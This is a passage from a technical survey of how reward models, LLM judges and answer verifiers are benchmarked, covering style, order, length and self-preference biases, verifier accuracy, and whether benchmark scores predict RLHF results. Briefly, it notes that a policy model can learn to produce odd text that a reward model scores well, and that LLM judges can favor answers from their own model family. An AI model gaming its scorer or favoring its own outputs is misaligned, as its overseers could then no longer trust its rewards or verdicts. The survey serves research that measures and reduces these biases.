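Skywork's model had the highest average of the nearly 40 that the team tested, but its accuracy on the hard cells was below chance, at 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. In those cells, it scored a more elaborate wrong answer higher than a plainer correct one about seven times in ten. The last two models in the table have almost the same average, but style affects them in opposite ways, with SOLAR doing slightly better when the correct answer is the plainer one.

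The chat results are less precise than the rest because, with 129 items, a single cell has a margin of error of almost 9 points. The incorrect detailed answers are also longer than the correct ones (406 tokens against 351), so even the normal cells slightly penalize a scorer that favors length.

One proposed fix is to have the reward model score correctness and verbosity separately, but this only helps if the model can detect errors. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for Nvidia's Nemotron model. The correctness score separated right from wrong answers in the safety domain, but the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

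### Rewording the input

Unlike RM-Bench, which changes style and correctness together, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes only the surface form of RewardBench's items. It applies 28 kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better, and measures how far pairwise accuracy falls.

Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers, or adding a random web address. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases by a Llama model, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. Each of the rest applies to only one kind of task. In Python programs, for instance, the team shortened variable names or added the comment "# bad" to every line of both answers.

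Not all of these changes preserve meaning exactly. Translation can lose nuance, so the team rejected translations that a similarity program scored as too different from the original. A few changes are deliberately adversarial, such as marking each line of the correct program "# bad" and each line of the wrong one "# good".

In RewardBench's mathematics items, every correct solution has its result in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%. High scores on these items therefore came partly from recognising the formatting.

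All ten leading models tested lost accuracy, including three generative ones. Among the seven scalar models, the best one on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

The team also trained its own reward models, one in the standard way and one to give paraphrases similar scores. The second used the loss

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where r is the model's score, x the prompt, y the answer, s its human rating and ỹ a paraphrase of the answer. The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, with a weight α that the team set to 10.

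| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | Paraphrase-trained, original items | Paraphrase-trained, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model lost 5 to 12 points from paraphrasing alone. Outside safety, most of the larger drops in the table came from more unusual inputs, which matter less to a developer whose users write ordinary prose. These inputs still matter in RLHF, because a policy model can learn to produce any odd text that scores well.

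Training on paraphrases also made the model more robust to types of changes that were not in its training data. However, its accuracy on the original items fell by 2 to 6 points, and in safety, which the training data did not cover, it got worse on the altered items too. An LLM judge rated outputs produced using the paraphrase-trained model better than those produced using the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons, which covered best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuning on answers selected that way.

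These results cover models available by early 2025, so they can't be used to rank today's models, but developers still use both tests. *AdaJudge* (2026) includes RM-Bench among its benchmarks, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to compare its training method, Crome, with standard training and with an earlier method for making reward models robust.

### Order and format in LLM judges

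A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect it. An LLM judge that compares two answers reads one first. Suppose the judge sees answer A as better than B by an amount d, and coming first adds a bonus b. A then leads by d + b when it comes first and by d − b when it comes second. Swapping the order changes the winner only if b is larger than d, so order bias affects which answer wins only when the judge sees the two as close.

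The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. If the judge gives numbers, averaging the two leads cancels the bonus and gives d. If it only names a winner, a program can count a win when both verdicts agree and a tie when they don't. Choosing the order at random requires only one judgment per pair and removes the bias from a model's average over many prompts, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

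Order bias now seems to be small on average. *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), by Fronset, a company that benchmarks models for business tasks, covers 54,334 judgments. Answers shown first averaged 7.87 out of 10, and answers shown last averaged 7.73. This 0.14-point gap measures bias only if better answers were no more likely to be shown first. It is still large enough to matter, because Fronset ranks a model only when the margin of error on its score is within 0.2 points.

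Format has a stronger effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Position bias was at most 0.04, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of Markdown. Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases after they recast answers as comprehensive lists, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). The average reversal rate across five presentation features was 28.6%. Some of these reversals may be noise, since a judge can also reverse its choice on a close pair when asked again with nothing changed. A fair test would subtract the reversal rate for these unchanged repeats.

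Soumik also compared nine countermeasures. With the best combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5%. The difference is too small to show that Flash is the better judge, but Flash costs about a fifteenth as much. For GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, the gains were too small to rule out chance.

### Length bias and automated stand-ins for votes

Length bias varies by judge. Soumik found that the Llama and Gemini judges clearly preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All of them usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so length alone did not determine their choices. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges showed length bias and a Skywork model did not. The direction can also change with the task. Fronset's judges picked longer answers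 for document analysis but much shorter ones for language identification, where winning answers averaged 58 tokens and losing ones 268. Developers therefore have to measure length bias for each judge and type of task rather than apply one standard correction.

Length bias matters most when an LLM judge replaces human voters, as in the automated benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Both give fixed prompts to the model under test and a baseline model, and the judge picks the better answer to each prompt. AlpacaEval has 805 mostly simple instructions, and the original Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. Each benchmark produces a win rate against the baseline within hours.

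With a judge that favors length, a model can raise its win rate just by writing more. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, which in outline is

P(model beats baseline) = σ(a + c · tanh(L/s) + g).

Here a is the model's advantage over the baseline, L is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient c measures the effect of length, and tanh levels off so that extremely long answers don't dominate. The term g lets the advantage vary with the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction after setting L to zero.

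Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, so that a and g are zero, and c is 0.8. When its answer is one standard deviation longer, its predicted chance of winning is σ(0.8 × 0.76), or about 65%, compared with 50% when the length term is removed.

The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a model's answers are longer because they cover more, the correction also removes credit the model deserves. Arena-Hard offers a similar adjustment for length and Markdown, with the same limitation.

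Arena launched its own stand-in, AutoEval, in July 2026. It uses a reward model trained on millions of votes, not a general-purpose judge. The reward model scores a new model's answer and a rival's answer to a real user's prompt. A program turns the difference between the scores into a probability of winning, which the usual ranking method treats as a vote.

Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the reward model's training data ended in April 2026. The rank correlation between AutoEval's scores and scores from human votes exceeded 0.98. AutoEval also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true scores differed by over 10 points. Its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5. But a reward model that imitates voters well also reproduces any bias they have toward style.

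### Preference for one's own answers

The headline finding of Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, is that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This is almost certainly a relative increase, because models win about half of their decided battles on average, and adding 70 percentage points would take a typical model above 100%. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model as judge would choose them 68% of the time.

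Comparing a judge's choices with people's is a better test of self-preference than counting how often the judge picks its own answers, because a strong model should win often. But even if a judge picks its own answers more often than people do, authorship may not be the cause. A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an early study of the subject, pointed out that judging an answer partly means answering the question again. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the judge is more likely to mark its own wrong answer correct, even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own.

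In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on questions the judge gets wrong. They compared how often it votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for other models' wrong answers. If the two rates are equal, the judge is judging those questions poorly rather than favoring itself. About half of the earlier findings of self-preference held up under this check.

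Raw scores can misleadingly suggest that a model favors or disfavors its own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than others', while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the experiment controlled for other differences between the answers.

A stricter measure subtracts both real quality and shared taste:

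self-preference = (judge's score for its own family's answer − judge's average score)
− (the same difference for human raters)
− (the average remaining difference for unrelated judges).

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applied this method to answers from Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models and found no self-preference, with all three estimates within 0.04 standard deviations of zero. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, used a similar calculation and found self-preference for most pairs of judge and related model. Self-preference therefore seems real for some judges but far from universal.

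A judge's measured bias toward its own answers also depends on whether the test uses rankings or scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank and score one another's medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. One GPT judge, Terra, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors, yet gave it a lower score than the other judges did. This can happen when a judge scores every answer harshly. A Qwen model inflated its own scores but ranked its answer above only 30.2% of competitors, because its answers were much weaker. Developers should check for bias in the output they use, which is the rankings if the judge picks winners and the scores if they serve as rewards.

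The safest practice is not to have a judge score answers from its own model family, but models can be related without sharing a family name. Li et al. (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges also favor "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that this bias is harder to detect.

### When a preference for style is an error

Style is also part of quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a scorer that ignored layout would be a poor guide to what readers want. Whether a scorer is wrong to favor a style depends on how much the style helps the reader and which other qualities it outweighs.

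A preference is always an error when it rests on a feature that has no value to anyone, such as being shown first or containing stray quotation marks. A preference for polish is also an error when it outweighs a decisive mistake. In RM-Bench's mathematics and code items, headings don't make a wrong result more useful. The chat items are more debatable, because a reader who wants background may reasonably prefer a 489-token answer with one factual slip to a correct 40-token summary. Low hard accuracy in mathematics and code is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the same figure in chat.

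The right style often depends on the prompt, so a scorer has to adjust to each one. Zhou and Li test this ability with prompts that each call for a different style, and their results show that it has improved slowly. The Skywork model that led RM-Bench got 64.7% of pairs right, only about three points less than its successor built on the same Llama model. Replacing a fixed preference for long answers with one for short answers would not help here.

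When the prompt leaves the style open, the standard has to come from the people who will use the answers. *PRIMEAPE* therefore measures length bias as how much more a judge favors longer answers than human annotators do. Between five and all twelve of its judges showed this bias, depending on the language and the criterion. The right annotators depend on the product. Markdown may please people reading on a screen, but the maker of a voice assistant should reject a judge that rewards it, even if that judge predicts website votes well.

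## Testing verifiers of answers and of reasoning steps

A reward model passes a test item if it scores the better answer higher, but a verifier must judge whether a single answer is right, so its benchmarks need correctness labels. *CompassVerifier* (2025) divides the work into outcome verification, which checks the final answer, and process verification, which looks for errors in the reasoning. Outcome benchmarks often include a reference answer, while in most process benchmarks the task is to find the first wrong step. Other benchmarks give an LLM judge two convincing answers, only one of which is correct.

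### Matching a final answer to a reference

Verifying an answer is not trivial even with a reference answer, because a correct answer can take many forms. If the reference is "−1 and 2", a verifier should also accept "x = 2 or x = −1".

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with problems from 41 public sources. The team first drew 2,000 problems for each of four types of answer: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice options and free text. After 22 language models had answered all 8,000 problems, a Llama model provisionally labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. The team then picked two apparently correct and two apparently incorrect answers to each problem. At least two annotators checked each of these answers, and another settled disagreements. The finished benchmark has 1,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The verifier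 sees the problem, the reference answer and one answer at a time.

A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 answers on which five strong models split three to two about correctness. They were selected from a pool of about 1.45 million. Human annotators found that only 291 of the 1,000 were correct, because large models accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones.

| Verifier | Numbers | Free text | VerifyBench, all | VerifyBench-Hard |
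|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule-based) | 85.6 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |

Most of the answers in the harder test are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9% (last row). GPT-4o's 72.6% is therefore weak evidence of skill. The imbalance probably also explains why math-verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions by fixed rules, beats GPT-4o on this test, since it rejects any answer it cannot match.

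Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the five models used to select the hard items. Because those models split three to two on every item, their average accuracy during selection had to be between 40% and 60%. In the published results they average 60.6%. Their low scores therefore partly reflect how the team chose the items, and a fair comparison would include only models that were not used in the selection.

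Many of the remaining errors come from the form of the answer. Verifiers often reject a correct list of values because they are in a different order from the reference, or a correct formula because it isn't simplified. GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 87.1% on answers with several numbers and 78.1% on equations.

Models also rely heavily on the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. A high score on VerifyBench is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would check answers to problems that nobody has solved.

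### Finding the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with correct final answers to measure how often bad reasoning still leads to a right answer. The experts found errors in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, 18.8% for the harder MATH problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two collections of olympiad-level problems.

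ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models and divided into steps. The verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The first two steps of the solution correctly use the cosine's 360° period to reduce 568° to 208°. The third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs, so the label is the third step. The solution ends with 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

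Only the earliest error counts because the steps after it are hard to label. A later step may follow correctly from a false result, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether that step is wrong.

Three experts with doctoral-level mathematical training checked each solution, with a reference solution to consult. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth expert and then a fifth until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never reached that agreement. Even among the flawed solutions that remained in the hardest collection, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8%. The discarded solutions probably included many of the subtlest errors, so verifiers may do worse in practice than on the benchmark.

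The main score combines two shares. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a and b, which stays low if either share is low. A verifier that passes every solution has a = 0% and b = 100%, so its ordinary average is 50% but its F1 is 0%. With a = 40% and b = 100%, the average is 70% and F1 is 57%. The score doesn't depend on how many of the solutions are flawed, because a is computed only on flawed solutions and b only on correct ones. In most machine-learning papers, F1 is instead the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

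Early process reward models did badly. Math-Shepherd scored 31.5, and the best existing model scored 42.1. GPT-4o, prompted to criticise each step, scored 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Math-Shepherd's training labels are a likely cause of its low score. Its developers estimated the quality of a step by how often solutions continued from it reached the correct final answer. If half of the correct answers to olympiad problems come with faulty reasoning, many faulty steps will get good labels. Zheng and colleagues instead trained a small Qwen model on human labels of steps, and it scored 56.5.

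### Which kinds of error a verifier misses

One overall score does not show which kinds of error a verifier misses, such as arithmetic slips or omitted conditions. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) therefore took correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection with human labels for each step, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to contain one known type of error. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers inspected 10% of the items and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

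The scores below are for people and for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model in the study. They use the benchmark's measure, which adjusts for a model's tendency to favor one verdict.

| Group | What the item contains | Items | People | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A redundant step | 758 | 80.2 | 50.4 |
| Simplicity | Circular reasoning | 758 | 81.7 | 58.8 |
| Soundness | A false statement | 757 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
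| Soundness | Steps that contradict each other | 758 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Soundness | A rule that does not apply here | 757 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| Soundness | A false statement made confidently | 757 | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Sensitivity | A missing condition | 756 | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| Sensitivity | A subtly altered statement | 750 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Sensitivity | A different, fully correct solution | 165 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
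| All | | 6,216 | 83.8 | 68.2 |

The best model of any kind, Google's Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8. For a developer who cares about correct proofs, the 60.3 on missing conditions is more worrying than the 50.4 on redundant steps, since a redundant step is wasteful but not false. The 99.4 on fully correct solutions is not impressive by itself, because those items contain no errors and a verifier can do well on them by passing everything. A small distilled DeepSeek model scored 100 on those items but 52.6 overall.

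Planting errors lets researchers count each type, but planted errors may not resemble those that models make naturally. Malik and colleagues found that reward models spot planted factual errors more easily than natural ones, and the same may be true of errors in reasoning steps.

### Checking proofs by frontier models

Both step benchmarks mostly contain problems with short final answers, and solutions by models that were far from the strongest even in 2025. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs by stronger models. It contains solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten mathematical competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. People spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. For the 78.5% of items that are open-ended, a verifier can't rely on recognising a final answer.

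Under the strict grading, a step fails if it depends on an earlier mistake or uses a theorem without showing that the theorem applies. By this standard, 1,080 steps are correct and 780 are not. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Verifiers that had done well on easier problems did poorly on Hard2Verify. When the task was to name the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 led on Hard2Verify with 69.7, and scored 85.8 when it labelled every step separately. These scores date from October 2025 and do not show how hard the test is for newer models.

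Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1's results on single steps show how an average can hide this. Its balanced accuracy was 56.2%, which is the mean of the shares of correct and incorrect steps that it labelled properly. The harmonic mean of the same shares was 24.7%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only 14% of incorrect ones. Its plain accuracy would be about 63%, five points higher than that of a program that accepted every step.

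Wrongly rejecting correct steps is also a problem, especially in long proofs, because one such error is enough to reject a correct proof. The solutions average about nine steps. If a verifier wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it would reject 37% of fully correct nine-step proofs (1 − 0.95⁹).

Increasing reasoning effort helped more than taking repeated votes. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its score on single steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking majority votes over up to 16 low-effort verdicts from a smaller model in the same series hardly improved the result, evidently because that model's mistakes were not random enough to cancel out.

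### Choosing between two persuasive answers

Many LLM judges compare answers without having to decide whether any of them is correct. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such judges can pick the correct answer when both look plausible. The researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o to each of a set of difficult problems with known solutions. They kept only the problems that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both answers come from the same model, their style offers few clues about which is correct.

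The benchmark has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. The labels came from automatic checks. GPT-4o-mini also checked the answers, and the team dropped those on which the two methods disagreed. This removed answers that the automatic checks had marked wrong only because of their format.

The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. A judge that guessed at random each time, without declaring ties, would therefore score only 25%. This helps explain how several judges trained for the task scored below 40%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that had it solve the problem first. Five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. OpenAI's o3-mini did best at 80.9%.

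Newer judges score higher. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores from 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 93.5% for Kimi-K3. These scores probably cover only the knowledge pairs, because each corresponds to a whole number of correct pairs out of 154. On the knowledge pairs, o3-mini had scored 67.5%.

The pairs are harder to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on a similar set made from its own answers. Developers who want a model to check its own work should therefore test it on its own mistakes.

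The evidence that checking is easier than solving is mixed. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. It was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in programming (59.5% against 73.8%). Pandit and colleagues report a clearer advantage for checking, since models labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, this is a weak test, because a model that approved all of its own steps would match its solving rate without checking anything. Its labels would agree with the experts' on exactly the steps it had got right.

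### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% on any mixture of answers. But a developer who uses the accepted answers needs to know how many of them are right, and that depends on the policy model. If p is the share of the policy model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

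share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If a policy model is right 20% of the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones out of 1,000, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If the policy model is right only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 right answers and 98 wrong ones, and only 16% of the accepted answers are right. On a benchmark like VerifyBench, where half the answers are right, 90% of the answers it accepted would be right.

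Accuracy can even favor a useless verifier. When 2% of answers are right, a program that rejects everything is 98% accurate.

On hard problems, the most valuable improvement to a verifier is to accept fewer wrong answers. Cutting f, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 10% to 1% raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 69% to 96% for the stronger policy model and from 16% to 65% for the weaker one. Raising t, the share of right answers accepted, from 90% to 100% adds only about two points for the stronger model and one for the weaker. Benchmarks should therefore report t and f separately, and developers should measure both on answers from the policy model they plan to use.

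### Having a right answer and picking it

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples. The verifier may still fail to find a right answer that is among the samples.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a program that picks at random among the accepted answers. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, then after N samples

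chance of picking a right answer = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N answers. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the result cannot exceed pt/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. The table applies the formula to the same verifier, assuming all problems are equally hard.

| Samples | Policy model right 20%: right answer present | Right answer picked | Policy model right 2%: right answer present | Right answer picked |
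|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 8% | 6% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 28% | 13% |
| 64 | 100% | 69% | 73% | 16% |

For the stronger policy model, 16 samples nearly reach the limit, and the other 48 add almost nothing. A program that picks the highest-scoring answer has a different limit, which can be higher or lower depending on how often the answers with the verifier's very highest scores are right.

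In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When they selected the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples, and the reward model also failed to do so.

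Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to grade-school problems and found it valid in more than 90% of them. The low result therefore doesn't mean that the right answers were lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had well-reasoned correct answers to select.

The reported gain was much larger where tests could check each answer automatically. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The benchmark's tests were used both to select an answer and to define success, so an incorrect program that passes them counts as a solution.

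In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs using the ordinary tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, and then checked the selected programs with much larger test sets. Programs that passed the ordinary tests failed the larger sets more often when weaker models had written them. Some of these models would not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because too many of their programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong.

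A wrong program can also do more harm than a right one does good. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses c, submitting an accepted answer is worthwhile only when more than c/(1 + c) of accepted answers are right. With c = 4 the threshold is 80%, so the 69% verifier would do more harm than good. With this penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even when the attempts were free. The share of accepted answers that are wrong grows with the number of attempts because a model solves easy tasks early. Later attempts go to hard tasks, where right answers are rare and the verifier's few false acceptances make up a larger share of the answers it accepts.

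On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs than of a weaker model's, so f depends on the model as well as the tests. Wrong programs can still make up a larger share of the weaker model's passing programs, because it writes so many more wrong ones.

Iyengar also discusses two complications that the simple formula leaves out. One is that problems differ in difficulty. On average, 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at a MATH problem succeed. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage after ten attempts would be 96%. It is actually 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The 97% in the table above is therefore too high for a realistic mix of easy and hard problems with the same average success rate.

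LLM judges also share mistakes. On a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if it raises f, the acceptance rate for wrong answers, by a larger factor than t, the acceptance rate for right answers. For example, if a policy model is right 20% of the time and voting raises t from 90% to 95% and f from 10% to 12%, that share falls from 69% to 66%. With real judges, voting raised f by a larger factor than t on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

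Iyengar estimated the error rates from a small labelled trial, typically 8 to 64 answers per problem, and used the formula to choose the number of samples and checks. The resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule for dividing effort between sampling and checking lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### What rule-based verifiers leave unchecked

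A proof checker such as Lean checks a proof exactly against the formal statement it receives, so it avoids the false acceptances that cause this limit. More samples can then only help, and rejecting a correct proof just means that another attempt is needed.

The formal statement may still differ from the intended question. If a translator leaves out a condition, the checker may accept a proof of an easier theorem. If the assumptions contradict each other, it will accept a proof of any conclusion. A developer therefore needs someone to check the translation, which a benchmark of finished proofs does not test.

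Unit tests verify a program's behavior only on the inputs they include. One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed a larger set that included decimals. Adding tests lowers the rate of false acceptances but cannot prove that the rate is zero.

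Tests can also reject correct programs. In CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, some problems allow several outputs but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out. Brown and colleagues ran the tests on solutions that the collection lists as correct, and at least one solution failed in 35 of 122 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Running each test suite several times on a known correct solution would expose many of these faults before anyone uses the suite to choose answers or train a model.

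## Checking that a benchmark score predicts results in use

A benchmark helps developers only if the scorers that do well on it also do well at choosing answers and training policy models. Researchers can check this by running many scorers on the benchmark, using each one for a real task with everything else held constant, and correlating the benchmark scores with the results.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, r. It is 1 when results rise in a straight line with scores, 0 when the two have no linear relation and −1 when results fall in a straight line as scores rise. Spearman's rank correlation does the same calculation on ranks, so it ignores how far apart the values are.

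A few very poor scorers can produce a high correlation by themselves, as with the two versions of RewardBench. But most developers choose among scorers near the top, where the differences are small.

The number of scorers tested also matters, and the compute required limits it. Researchers can test best-of-N sampling by generating the answers once and using every scorer to select from the same pool, but testing RLHF requires a separate training run for each scorer. This is why the largest best-of-N study below covers 113 scorers, while the RLHF studies cover between six and 17.

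### RewardBench 2 in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues ran both checks for RewardBench 2. For best-of-N sampling, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, coding, instruction following, factual knowledge, general reasoning and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest, and the team graded Tulu on those picks alone.

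The correlation between the average benchmark score and the average result was 0.87. Even with this strong correlation, the typical error in predicting a result from a score is about half the spread of the results (√(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49). A developer can safely reject a reward model with a very low score, but a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that a model will select better answers.

Among the single domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with results overall, and Math was a good predictor of results in both mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests measures the skills they cover.

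The RLHF results were different. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO and averaged the results on nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as the team's reward models scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the Tulu model to about the level of the DPO version, so a higher benchmark score within that range made almost no difference.

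The team trained under several settings and reported the best checkpoint from each run. This is a sensible way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline later in training. A developer who can't test every checkpoint may see larger differences between reward models.

Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy model had different starting points. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training the Tulu model, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Some reward models with top benchmark scores did not improve the policy model at all. Results also fell sharply when the reward model had been trained on different prompts, as when one trained only on the Skywork data scored answers to Tulu prompts. The difference in starting points had the larger effect, which remained when the team changed the strength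 of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

For RLHF, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a new reward model with a leading model's training data and settings rather than download its weights. They recommend starting from a model in the same lineage as the policy model and including prompts like those used in RLHF. For best-of-N sampling, a downloaded reward model is usually good enough.

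The experiment included only reward models with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as the Tulu model, because mixing tokenizers is complicated in PPO. It therefore does not show how well a reward model from a different family, such as Qwen, would have worked for training the Tulu model.

### Letting real users judge the trained models

Malik and colleagues measured results with automatic tests. Frick, Li and colleagues used human votes when they built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which they describe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The first of PPE's two parts contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Arena users on answers from 20 language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, each with 32 answers from one of four models. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were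 right, since a scorer has little to tell apart when nearly all the answers are wrong or nearly all are right.

They then computed 12 metrics to find out which would best predict success in training.

| Part | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
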